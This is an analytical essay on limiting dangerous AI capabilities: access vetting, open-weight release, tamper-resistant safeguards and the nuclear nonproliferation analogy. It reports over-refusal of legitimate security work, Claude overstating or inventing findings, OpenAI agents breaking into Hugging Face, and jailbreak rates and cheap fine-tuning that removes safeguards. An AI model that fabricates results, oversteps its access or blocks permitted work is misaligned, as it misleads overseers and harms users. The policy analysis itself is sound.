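Identity checks would reduce this kind of copying more than they would reduce espionage. If the check in the screening example had caught 95% of the 24,000 fraudulent accounts, 1,200 would have remained. At the same rate of use, those accounts would have collected about 800,000 exchanges instead of 16 million. The copiers could have used each account more heavily, but that would have made them easier to notice.

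### The burden on legitimate users

To find a campaign spread over thousands of accounts, a provider has to keep records and compare them. Many businesses don't want their records kept, because their prompts contain trade secrets or customers' data. OpenAI does not automatically promise Daybreak members zero data retention, under which it would keep no copy of their exchanges. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* that Anthropic has introduced a system for businesses that combines zero retention with automated monitoring for misuse. The monitoring could catch a plainly harmful request as it arrives, but it would probably be less useful against copying, where the evidence is a pattern across many individually harmless requests.

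OpenAI doesn't accept individual applications for Red, and Daybreak is unavailable in some regions, so an independent researcher who finds flaws in widely used software may have to use a weaker tool than a bank does. In August, before Astra's release, many defenders were already complaining that the leading models refused too many of their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

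The restrictions have since tightened. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it acknowledged that stricter default limits would obstruct some legitimate research and that the model was less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. OpenAI had reason for caution because the new model was better at exploiting browser flaws. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that in an internal test on recently disclosed flaws, the model ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for its predecessor.

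Some researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Blue leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA. This objection is strong where open models are already good enough for an attack, since the limits slow only the people who obey them, but weaker for abilities that only the newest closed models have. OpenAI says thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak, but that number alone doesn't show whether the right ones got in.

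A rejected applicant has little recourse. OpenAI's support staff can't override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it, and paying for a contract does not guarantee access. People who never applied to Daybreak have made similar complaints. *Пользователи ChatGPT жалуются на внезапные блокировки аккаунтов без предупреждения* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes several ChatGPT users who said in November that OpenAI had closed their accounts without warning. One said that OpenAI rejected his appeals within minutes, and another said that it had linked him to an account it had closed earlier. OpenAI had not explained the closures, and some may have been justified. But linking accounts is also an obvious way to find copiers, so a provider that looks harder for them will probably close more innocent users' accounts.

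### Dependable limits and dependable tools

Because refusals are partly a product of alignment, reliable goal-setting would help a provider enforce its limits. OpenAI's tests of its recent models give some idea of how much difference this could make. When testers used jailbreaks to make forbidden cyber requests, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

That is still too high to rely on refusals alone. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance, someone who made eight attempts would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once. Progress can also reverse. In its safety report on GPT-6.2, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI acknowledges that resistance to jailbreaks had weakened before it adjusted the models' refusals.

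If refusals became almost perfect, a provider could let most people use a strong model with little identity checking, because they couldn't obtain its dangerous abilities. The provider would need to vet only the people for whom it relaxed the refusals. In the screening example, this would reduce wrongful rejections from about 20,000 to about 200. However, legitimate users would find it harder to get around a mistaken refusal, so a fair appeals process would matter more.

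A more reliable model would also help the 5 malicious users whom the provider wrongly admitted. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude sometimes overstated its findings or made them up, so the attackers had to check its work. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A model that dependably pursued its user's goal would presumably overstate or invent findings less often.

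The first section's 50-step plan gives a rough upper limit for this effect. If each of the 5 users tried such a plan once, raising the success rate from 0.5% to 95% would raise the expected number of successes from about 0.025 to 4.75. To bring that number back to 0.025, the provider would have to catch about 99.97% of malicious applicants instead of 95%. A check based on documents and stated purposes is unlikely to be that accurate.

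A provider could reduce this danger by giving approved users narrower permissions. Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that OpenAI designed the model to stay within the agreed scope of a security test. If such limits were reliable, the water company's engineer could get a model that attacked only the company's own systems, and an impostor who took over her account could use it for little else.

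The model would still need to know which systems belonged to the company. The spies in 2025 lied to Claude about who they were and what they were doing, and a model with exactly the goal its provider intended could believe the same lie. The provider would need confirmation from the systems' owner. Getting it takes time and is hardest for independent researchers. Better goal-setting would also do little to stop people from copying the model's ordinary answers, because a perfectly obedient model would still help its customers with their code.

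## Limiting the open release of model weights

People whom a provider turns away can instead download an open-weight model and, with enough hardware, run it themselves. Nobody checks who they are or what they ask. With a closed model, the company can watch for abuse. Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could help develop biological weapons, and it banned and reported the accounts, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Publication is also permanent, because a developer can delete its own file but not the copies that other people have downloaded. Anthropic could switch off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because its customers had no copies.

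Reliable goal-setting makes the number of holders matter more. In the first section's example, greater reliability also makes long harmful plans much more likely to succeed. With 10 holders, better goal-setting lowers the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe from about 5% to about 1%. With 10,000 holders, the chance stays close to 100% because attacks replace accidents as the likely cause. The example uses pessimistic inputs, but it shows how wide release could cancel the safety benefit of better goal-setting.

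If a developer published a goal-setting method that required only some further training, attackers could also apply it to models they had downloaded years before. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025 (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). A model that was too erratic at release to carry out a long attack could become dangerous without any new release of weights, and no test at the time would have revealed this. Developers would still have a good reason to publish the method, because thousands of well-meaning users would have fewer accidents.

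### How far open models lag

Open-weight models have so far trailed the best closed ones, which gives defenders some warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. Epoch AI measured the delay with an index that combines scores from many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average delay was four months, or six if the open model had to score higher than the closed one.

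In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models on hacking alone. AISI set the models 70 short tasks, the hardest of which usually call for at least ten years' experience in cybersecurity. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro about as well as one released five months before it.

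AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a whole attack. In a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a model had to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released just under seven months earlier. AISI therefore puts the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. V4-Pro lagged further on this test, doing worse than a seven-month-old model that was not among the best at hacking even when it was released.

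The simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real attack would be harder. But AISI did not try special techniques to get the most out of the open models, and it thinks it slightly underestimated those models. The results do not measure the models' abilities in biology or other fields.

Other researchers have found similar delays. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), matched GLM-5.2 to earlier American models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), on the personal website yaroslavvb, used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two later results, including one for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model.

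| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb, June | GLM-5.2, general ability | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, September | Open models, reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The October figure for the hacking gap is larger than CAISI's July figure, but the two organisations used different tests, so the difference doesn't show that the gap has widened.

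Many of these figures may be too low. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it adds that some companies hosting open models may run them badly, which would make the gap look larger. The choice of test can matter a lot, as CAISI's results show. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. GLM-5.2 scored 75% to Opus 4.8's 87% on a well-known public test of fixing software, and 42% to 61% on a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language.

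Epoch also leaves out models that companies do not release to the public. Anthropic's partners had access to Claude Mythos Preview in April. In CAISI's tests of attacks on a browser component, it achieved 57% of the available goals, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2. AISI says Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 represent some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen, and it does not know whether open models will match them as quickly as they matched earlier models.

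Open models can already be used to do real damage, even if they lag behind the leading models. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them. An attacker could have done this on private hardware, where no provider could see the work.

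### Delaying release or forbidding it

Toner would rather build defences than try to contain a capability indefinitely. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. She suggests preparing for hacking by helping the operators of power grids and other essential services rebuild their security, putting the newest models' defensive skills into widely used software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biological attacks, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines and drugs that work on many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and improving disease detection. She stresses that she is not an expert in either field and offers these ideas as a sketch.

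Governments and companies can give defenders more time to prepare by delaying the open release of a new capability for a year or two, or by predicting the capability sooner. Suppose an electricity company needs 24 months to replace its vulnerable software, and open models lag closed ones by 7 months. If the company starts when the first closed model acquires the dangerous skill, attackers with open models will have 17 months to use it before the software is replaced. Delaying open release by a year would cut this to 5 months. If a forecast also let the company start six months earlier, it would finish in time.

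Toner admits that the buffer may be too short. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she doesn't like our chances. Even a single threat could cause huge damage if the necessary defences were hard to build. She also worries that someone will find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. A published method of reliable goal-setting could be such a technique, and it would leave no buffer for those models.

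Supporters of a lasting prohibition would choose a level of ability, such as that of an expert virologist, and forbid the open release of any model that reached it. They can argue that a government can later reverse its decision to delay a harmless model, but nobody can take back a dangerous one after its release. They can also argue that some defences will never be good enough, since a software company can repair a flaw in days while a population may wait months for a vaccine. Toner says that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang explicitly want to indefinitely prevent such abilities from spreading. But when she presses other advocates of nonproliferation, she often finds that they want something closer to her own view, such as delaying open releases by a year or two.

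A ban would also have to cover the developers who publish the strongest models. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model when Z.ai released it, and an American law would not stop Z.ai, which is based in Beijing, from publishing a successor. China might agree to limits, however. In Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, said that if models at the level of Mythos are risky, China won't want them to be open either. Without such an agreement, a ban would work much like one of Toner's delays, lasting only until a developer outside it reached the forbidden level.

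American law is also unsettled. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but thinks any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only if applied at the right chokepoints. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking risks of some closed models, but it does not yet cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

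### How much a model helps a novice

The case for banning virologist-level models depends on how much they would help someone who is not a virologist. Hong and colleagues tested this in a trial published in 2026, in which 153 novices attempted a core sequence of laboratory tasks, some with help from mid-2025 AI models and some without. The sequence was completed by 5.2% of those with AI help and 6.6% of those without it.

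Those percentages match 4 of 77 people and 5 of 76, so the groups differed by one success. With so few successes, the trial cannot exclude a moderate effect in either direction. A rough 95% interval for the effect of AI help runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better, and an extra 6 points would nearly double the success rate. The trial still makes it unlikely that those models turned most novices into competent laboratory workers.

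Today's free models are probably stronger than the ones the participants used. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. The trial also provides little evidence about people with some training, who may need more help with planning than with basic technique. Reliable goal-setting might help them, but it would probably do much less for a beginner who can't keep cell cultures alive.

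### Safeguards that stay with the weights

Developers can try to build protections into the model itself, most commonly refusals. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused in ten attack-building exercises whose prompts did not mention a harmful purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI left the model's built-in refusals in place, so an attacker who trained them away would get more help than the model gave in these tests.

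Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a model's safeguards survive such retraining. One approach produces a fragile model that loses many of its useful abilities if someone tries to retrain it. Hoscilowicz considers this only moderately feasible and would treat it as a deterrent. He also discusses releasing a model in encrypted form, so that people could run it but not easily change it, but the encryption makes a large model far too slow to be practical. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers could generally undo the tamper-resistance methods available by 2025 within several hundred steps of further training.

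O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of models by filtering their training data. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove material related to biological weapons. A keyword search flagged any document with at least two terms from a list. The strictest filter discarded every flagged document, about 8% of those in the main phase of training. For the final phase, a lighter filter used a small AI classifier to keep flagged documents that were harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

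The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. This training ran for 10,000 steps and took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, but the models still did poorly on questions about dangerous biology. Retraining on harmless data did not weaken the protection either, though it quickly undid the main alternative, circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its own internal activity when it handles a dangerous subject. The filtering caused no visible loss in unrelated abilities.

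Filtering did not stop the models from using information they were given, and the filtered models did well when the researchers supplied the abstract of a relevant paper with each question. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, but no defence withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the documents. O'Brien and colleagues note that a model adds little in this case, because a person who can find the documents can also read them. That is less reassuring if goal-setting becomes reliable, since a dependable AI agent could find the documents, work out a plan from them and follow it.

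Filtering training data still has an advantage over refusals, because setting a model's goals can make it help but can't give it knowledge it never learned. The method probably suits biology better than hacking, since a model has to understand how software fails in order to write secure software. No one has yet shown that filtering works on models close to the size of GLM-5.2, and O'Brien and colleagues tested factual knowledge with quiz questions instead of laboratory work.

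Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can also estimate the worst that an attacker could do with them. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how the company trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" danger level. It was at most slightly better at biology than other open models.

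This is a more demanding test than checking whether a model refuses, but it covers only the techniques available at the time. A later advance in goal-setting could make the same weights more dangerous than the test showed. The comparison with other open models also becomes weaker each time a developer uses it. If every release were 5% more capable than the last, each would look like a small step, but 15 of them would double the capability that anyone could download.

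### The case for open release

Many safety researchers need access to model weights. AISI says some of its work on model transparency depends on them, and Hoscilowicz and O'Brien's team both ran their experiments on models whose weights they had. An outside researcher can ask a closed model questions but usually can't examine its internal activity or retrain it.

Open models can also be cheaper and more dependable for customers. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A company that runs its own copy doesn't have to send its data to a provider, and nobody else can change or withdraw the model. That last point mattered to the businesses that lost access to Claude Fable 5 for nearly three weeks.

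Defenders sometimes need a model without someone else's safeguards. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use Claude to investigate, but Claude's safeguards misclassified the work as an attack. CBS News reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. That month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging governments not to prohibit open weights. Anthropic did not sign, but SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that it also opposed blanket bans.

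Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both could be right, since a software company with skilled staff can use an open model the day it appears, while a hospital has to wait for its suppliers. Vetted access to closed models, such as OpenAI's Daybreak programme, could also meet some of the need Hugging Face had, if approval came quickly enough.

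Openness also encourages competition. *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, argues that Chinese models win customers largely on price, because any company with servers can host them and the hosts undercut one another. It proposes giving developers antitrust protection when they cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, they would publish capable open models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. It concedes that few models would be both strong enough to beat the Chinese ones and safe to publish. Competition also leaves each seller with less power, which matters if the people running a closed developer might abuse its models.

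Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, adds that most countries can't train an advanced model. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the chips used for AI. A government elsewhere can still download a finished model and adapt it to its own language and laws. Gomes argues that if rich countries restrict open models without offering a supervised alternative, people will turn to unofficial copies, foreign providers and smuggled chips, and authorities will see less of what they do.

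His evidence for this comes mostly from other kinds of restriction. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of 302 organisations knew or suspected that staff were using forbidden public AI tools. The survey shows that people get around bans, but the tools' providers may still be able to monitor this use even if employers can't.

Events in 2026 offer a closer comparison, though still a weak one. Dawn reported that interest in open models, especially Chinese ones, grew after the US government restricted closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI in June. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. Most of that period came before the restrictions, so price probably explains more of the change than they do. Customers who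 lose access to a closed model may well switch to an open one, but restricting open models would not necessarily push them to illicit copies. A hospital that could not download a model would probably buy access to a closed one, where a provider could monitor its use, while an attacker would be more likely to look for a leaked copy.

Gomes would rather put controls in the chips and let weights circulate. His first rule would require chips to keep a signed record of every training run above a certain size. This rule would miss the retraining that makes an open model dangerous, because removing a model's safeguards takes very little computation. In a 2024 experiment that Gomes cites, researchers did it with ten training examples, for less than $0.20, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. He uses the experiment to show that closed models are vulnerable too, which is true when the provider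 sells fine-tuning.

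## How far the comparison with nuclear nonproliferation holds

Proposals to control AI by restricting chips borrow from the effort to control nuclear weapons by restricting their fuel. Jet engines, radar and electronic computers date from the same decade as the atomic bomb and have spread almost everywhere, but only nine states have the bomb. Whether governments could limit AI in a similar way depends on what kept the bomb from spreading and how much of that also applies to AI.

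### How the nuclear regime works

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is a bargain between states that had tested nuclear weapons and states that had not. The first group promised not to pass the weapons on and agreed to negotiate in good faith about disarmament, with no deadline. The others promised not to acquire them, and in return could get help with civilian nuclear technology. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads a grant programme on nuclear risk, writes in the magazine Asterisk that the early treaty was more a signal than a barrier. France and China declined to join at first, as did several states with weapons programmes, including India, Israel and Pakistan. Membership has since grown to 191.

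The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that members do not divert civilian nuclear material into weapons. Members declare what they have, and inspectors look for losses. The agency counts material in "significant quantities", each roughly what a state would need to make a bomb, allowing for waste. That is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. If the material could go almost straight into a weapon, the agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month.

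Even a fixed threshold is hard to police in a large plant. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium from used reactor fuel each year and inspectors can measure the flow to within 1%, their uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. They therefore also need cameras, seals and frequent visits.

Inspectors also missed what states did not declare. In the 1990s the IAEA discovered that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium and that Iraq had a hidden weapons programme. It responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and quicker access, but only in the roughly 140 states that have accepted it. Robichaud thinks a patient cheater would probably still succeed. The treaty allows members to enrich uranium for power stations, so a state can come very close to a weapon without breaking it.

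Exporting countries tightened their rules after India tested what it called a peaceful nuclear explosive in 1974. They listed the items they would sell only under IAEA safeguards, and they formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets voluntary guidelines for sensitive exports. The United States repeated its promises to defend allies that gave up the bomb, while the Soviet Union suppressed its own allies' nuclear ambitions. States that defied the system risked sanctions or attack, as when Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

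### Why most states never built the bomb

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. He had received a secret study estimating that eight more states might get them within ten years, and that many others could follow as costs fell two- to fivefold. Most forecasters at the time thought the spread was inevitable, partly because they assumed that any state able to build the bomb would build it. After 1974, however, only North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa acquired the bomb, and South Africa later dismantled its six warheads.

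Robichaud concludes that there are only nine nuclear-armed states because nearly all the others weighed the pros and cons and decided against the bomb. Knowledge of how to build one spread early, and even fairly poor countries could do it if they were determined enough. Controls on material made a bomb slower and more expensive to build, and alliances made it less necessary. He thinks a worldwide norm against acquiring the weapons may have mattered more than either. A government could join the NPT and a regional nuclear-free zone to show its neighbours that it was not arming, which gave them less reason to arm themselves.

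Nobody can neatly separate these causes, because a government that rejected the bomb as too expensive was partly responding to the controls. But denying countries material could not have stopped the spread of weapons by itself. About a dozen countries, including Sweden, Canada and Australia, seriously considered or pursued nuclear weapons from the 1950s on, and the rich industrial ones could have made their own bomb fuel.

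The fact that only nine countries have nuclear weapons is less encouraging for AI than it seems. Roughly 195 governments had to choose whether to acquire them, and about 5% have them today. If 10,000 organisations could obtain a dangerous AI system and 5% of them did, there would be 500 holders. The pressures that restrained governments would also have little effect on a terrorist group, which has no trade to cut off and no use for a defence treaty.

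A bargain between states is more plausible. A government with leading AI systems could offer its allies access and protection if they agreed not to build their own. OpenAI's supply of cyber models to NATO and several European agencies is a small step towards this, although a company cannot promise to defend a country. Allies would also have to trust the supplier. The European Union's cybersecurity agency lost its access to Claude Mythos Preview after a US order in June 2026, which gives European governments a reason to want their own models. Sharing technology can also aid proliferation. In the 1950s, the United States shared civilian nuclear facilities abroad through its Atoms for Peace programme and helped more countries acquire the means to make bomb fuel.

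### Deterrence for great powers, denial for terrorists

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues apply the nuclear precedent differently to great powers than to terrorists and small rogue states. They hope threats will deter great powers, which have a lot to lose. They consider terrorists less predictable and would limit their capabilities instead.

The part of the plan aimed at terrorists closely follows the nuclear regime. Governments would track AI chips as they track enriched uranium, from the first sale to verified disposal. Developers would guard model weights as governments guard weapon secrets. AI companies would screen users for malicious requests, as DNA suppliers can screen orders for known pathogens. Toner's objection, that a small group needs fewer chips every year, applies to this part of the plan.

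For great powers, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which either side's attack would have led to its own ruin. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the world through AI must expect its rivals to disable the project. They would begin by spying on it, and might then bribe an insider to tamper with the training data or hack the training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If that failed, they could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, then fire missiles at the data centre itself, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

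Hendrycks and colleagues believe this standoff already exists, because they consider sabotage fairly easy and protection very hard. Burying a large data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal staff could still reach it. To keep the standoff stable, they propose that states agree not to fortify data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. States would also build data centres far from cities, make clear what would provoke each kind of attack, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs consumer services.

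A nuclear power can wait for an enemy to strike before retaliating, but a saboteur has to act before the rival's project succeeds. Because the saboteur's intelligence is incomplete, it may attack a harmless project or act too late. Sabotage may also delay a programme without ending it. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2010, but Israel and the United States were still bombing Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025. A delay could be enough if the rivals use it to reach an agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues do not want the standoff to last for decades, and they expect the threat of sabotage to make states more willing to accept inspections.

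### Three objections to the nuclear comparison

The political scientist Michael Horowitz and the analyst Lauren Kahn reject the comparison in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They argue that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, that it has no ingredient governments can reliably withhold, and that its strategic value comes in degrees, whereas a state either has nuclear weapons or does not.

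Restricting AI would mean giving up many benefits because it has so many uses. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, so a country can forgo it and still prosper. A country without AI would fall behind in medicine, industry and many other fields. Horowitz and Kahn add that physics doctorates also make it easier for countries to build weapons of mass destruction, but nobody regulates doctorates as weapons.

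Governments can control the most dangerous part of a technology without restricting all of it. Nuclear rules focus on enriching uranium and separating plutonium, and hospitals can still use radioactive medicines. Governments could similarly restrict the largest training runs, or access to a few dangerous abilities, and let schools and shops use ordinary models freely. The comparison between AI models and people with physics doctorates is weak, because a university takes years to train one physicist, whereas anyone with a model's weights can copy it in minutes.

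Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control an ingredient that others can't get elsewhere. They think chips don't meet this condition because smugglers already move them in large numbers, Chinese companies may learn to make equally good ones, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs.

The countries that supplied nuclear technology never fully controlled it. Many countries have uranium ore, and ordinary reactors produce plutonium. The hard part is turning either into bomb fuel, and Robichaud places the choke point at the plants that do this. The supply of advanced chips is at least as concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates their production and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Nuclear controls also failed to stop A.Q. Khan, often called the father of Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme,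 from building a sophisticated illicit supply network, yet the number of nuclear-armed states stayed low.

The argument about algorithms is harder to answer. Eight kilograms of plutonium is about as dangerous today as it was in 1968, but a limit on chips becomes outdated as algorithms improve. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls can delay other countries from catching up, but deny that they can stop the technology from spreading.

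The comparison weakens further because model weights can be copied. A thief who copies them can run them immediately on rented chips, whereas someone who steals a bomb design still has to make the plutonium, so weights are closer to a finished weapon than to a design. Inspectors can also discover that a warhead is missing by counting, but copying weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft.

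Horowitz and Kahn's last objection is that an AI model's strategic value depends on how it compares with everyone else's. An old model therefore gives its owner much less than an old, crude nuclear weapon, which still changes how other states treat its owner. They allow that superintelligence might be an exception if it gave its creator a lasting lead, but they consider the concept ambiguous and unproven.

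For terrorism, AI may have a threshold, as nuclear weapons do. A model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen can still do so when much better models exist, just as an old bomb still explodes. But running that model takes only a few chips, and governments can do little to control so few. Huge clusters matter in competition between states, but there the value of AI depends mostly on how it compares with rivals' AI, so the threshold is less clear. The nuclear regime had both a clear threshold and a scarce ingredient to control, whereas AI's threshold is clearest for terrorism, where the necessary chips are hardest to withhold.

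### Inspecting AI and its private owners

Nuclear inspectors can often distinguish civilian work from military work by measuring how enriched the uranium is. Most power stations use uranium enriched to about 5% or less, while bombs normally use uranium enriched to about 90%. There is no similar measurement for AI. When a model looks for a software flaw, the computation would look the same from outside whether a company wanted to repair the flaw or a thief wanted to exploit it.

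Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" face a related problem, according to Robichaud. The IAEA can do its job because experts agree on how a safe reactor runs, which activities could lead to a bomb and how to monitor them, but they have not reached similar agreement about AI. He thinks inspectors could locate large training clusters but would struggle to tell whether anyone was using them for harm.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could eventually carry out inspections. An AI inspector would read the code and commands at a data centre and report only whether the site was within the agreed limits, whereas a human inspector might also learn trade or military secrets. They call the idea speculative, and it would require each country to trust a system that works inside its most sensitive buildings.

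Private companies own the leading AI models and sell access to them, whereas governments built the first nuclear bombs in secret. A nonproliferation treaty could still cover these companies, because governments can make treaty promises on their behalf. For example, private utilities run most of Japan's nuclear power stations, and the IAEA inspects them under an agreement with the Japanese government. A bigger obstacle than private ownership is that governments would first need authority over their own AI companies, and in the United States much of the present oversight is voluntary.

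Horowitz and Kahn would build on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common standards for air travel, rather than on a nuclear-style regime. These bodies work well when everyone gains from following the standards, as airlines do from avoiding crashes. They can also help against deliberate harm, as the aviation body does by setting rules for airport security. But they depend on the people operating the technology wanting it to be safe, and a group that has downloaded a model to attack a hospital won't follow the standards.

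### What changes when the system obeys

No government has yet had an AI system that reliably pursued the goal it was given, so how such systems would affect this comparison can only be inferred. The clearest change would be that reliable goal-setting made an AI system more like a warhead, which has no aims of its own. A government that owns a warhead worries mostly about who can order its use. An unreliable AI system, by contrast, is a threat even to its owner, somewhat like a pathogen in a poorly run laboratory.

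If developers could reliably set the goals of AI systems, deterrence would make more sense. Threatening a government may restrain leaders whose AI systems obey them, but it does not restrain a system that ignores the government. Promises between states would also be more dependable. If a state promised that its AI systems would never attack power grids, the systems would comply for as long as the state chose to keep its promise.

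Reliable goal-setting would also make it quicker to turn a civilian system into a weapon. A state that enriches uranium for power stations needs time to enrich it further and build a bomb, which gives inspectors a chance to notice. A company that owns a dependable system for finding software flaws could change its instructions in a minute and use it for attacks. The IAEA's one-month target for detecting missing bomb material would be too slow for such a change.

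Most of the other differences would remain. A model that reliably pursues the goals it is given would be as easy to copy as one that doesn't and would have as many uses, and the cost of building an equally capable model would fall as fast. Better goal-setting would therefore give governments a stronger reason to want a regime like the nuclear one, but not the physical advantages that made that regime possible.

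### Whether rivals would still cooperate

A rival's AI system can threaten a state in two ways. The rival might lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, including the rival. Or the rival might keep control and use it to dominate others. Reliable goal-setting would reduce the first danger, which both sides share, but would leave the second, over which their interests conflict.

A simple game with hypothetical payoffs illustrates the possible effect. Two states each decide whether to race for superintelligence. If either loses control, both lose 100 points. If a state wins the race and keeps control, it gains 20 points and its rival loses 60. When both race, each has the same chance of losing control, and if neither does, each has an even chance of winning. The table shows one state's average result.

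| Chance that a racing state loses control | Neither races | Only this state races | Only its rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | −4 | −68 | −49 |
| 1% | 0 | +19 | −60 | −22 |

When the chance is 20%, a state does better by holding back if it is confident that its rival will too, so the two governments mainly need to reassure each other, which talks and inspections can do. At 1%, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so an agreement would need penalties strong enough to outweigh the temptation to cheat. With these payoffs, racing becomes the better choice regardless of what the rival does once the chance falls below about 17%.

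Hendrycks and colleagues fear that governments would accept risks of that size. They recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. They argue that without coordination, whether a state starts fully automated AI research will depend on how likely it thinks a loss of control is. Better goal-setting would make starting an easier decision.

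However, racing would also become less destructive. If both states race, each loses an average of 22 points at the lower risk and 49 at the higher one. Better goal-setting would therefore benefit both states if they were going to race anyway, but harm both if it led them to abandon mutual restraint, because each one's result would fall from 0 to −22. The effect of reliability on great-power rivalry depends on whether fear of losing control is now holding anyone back.

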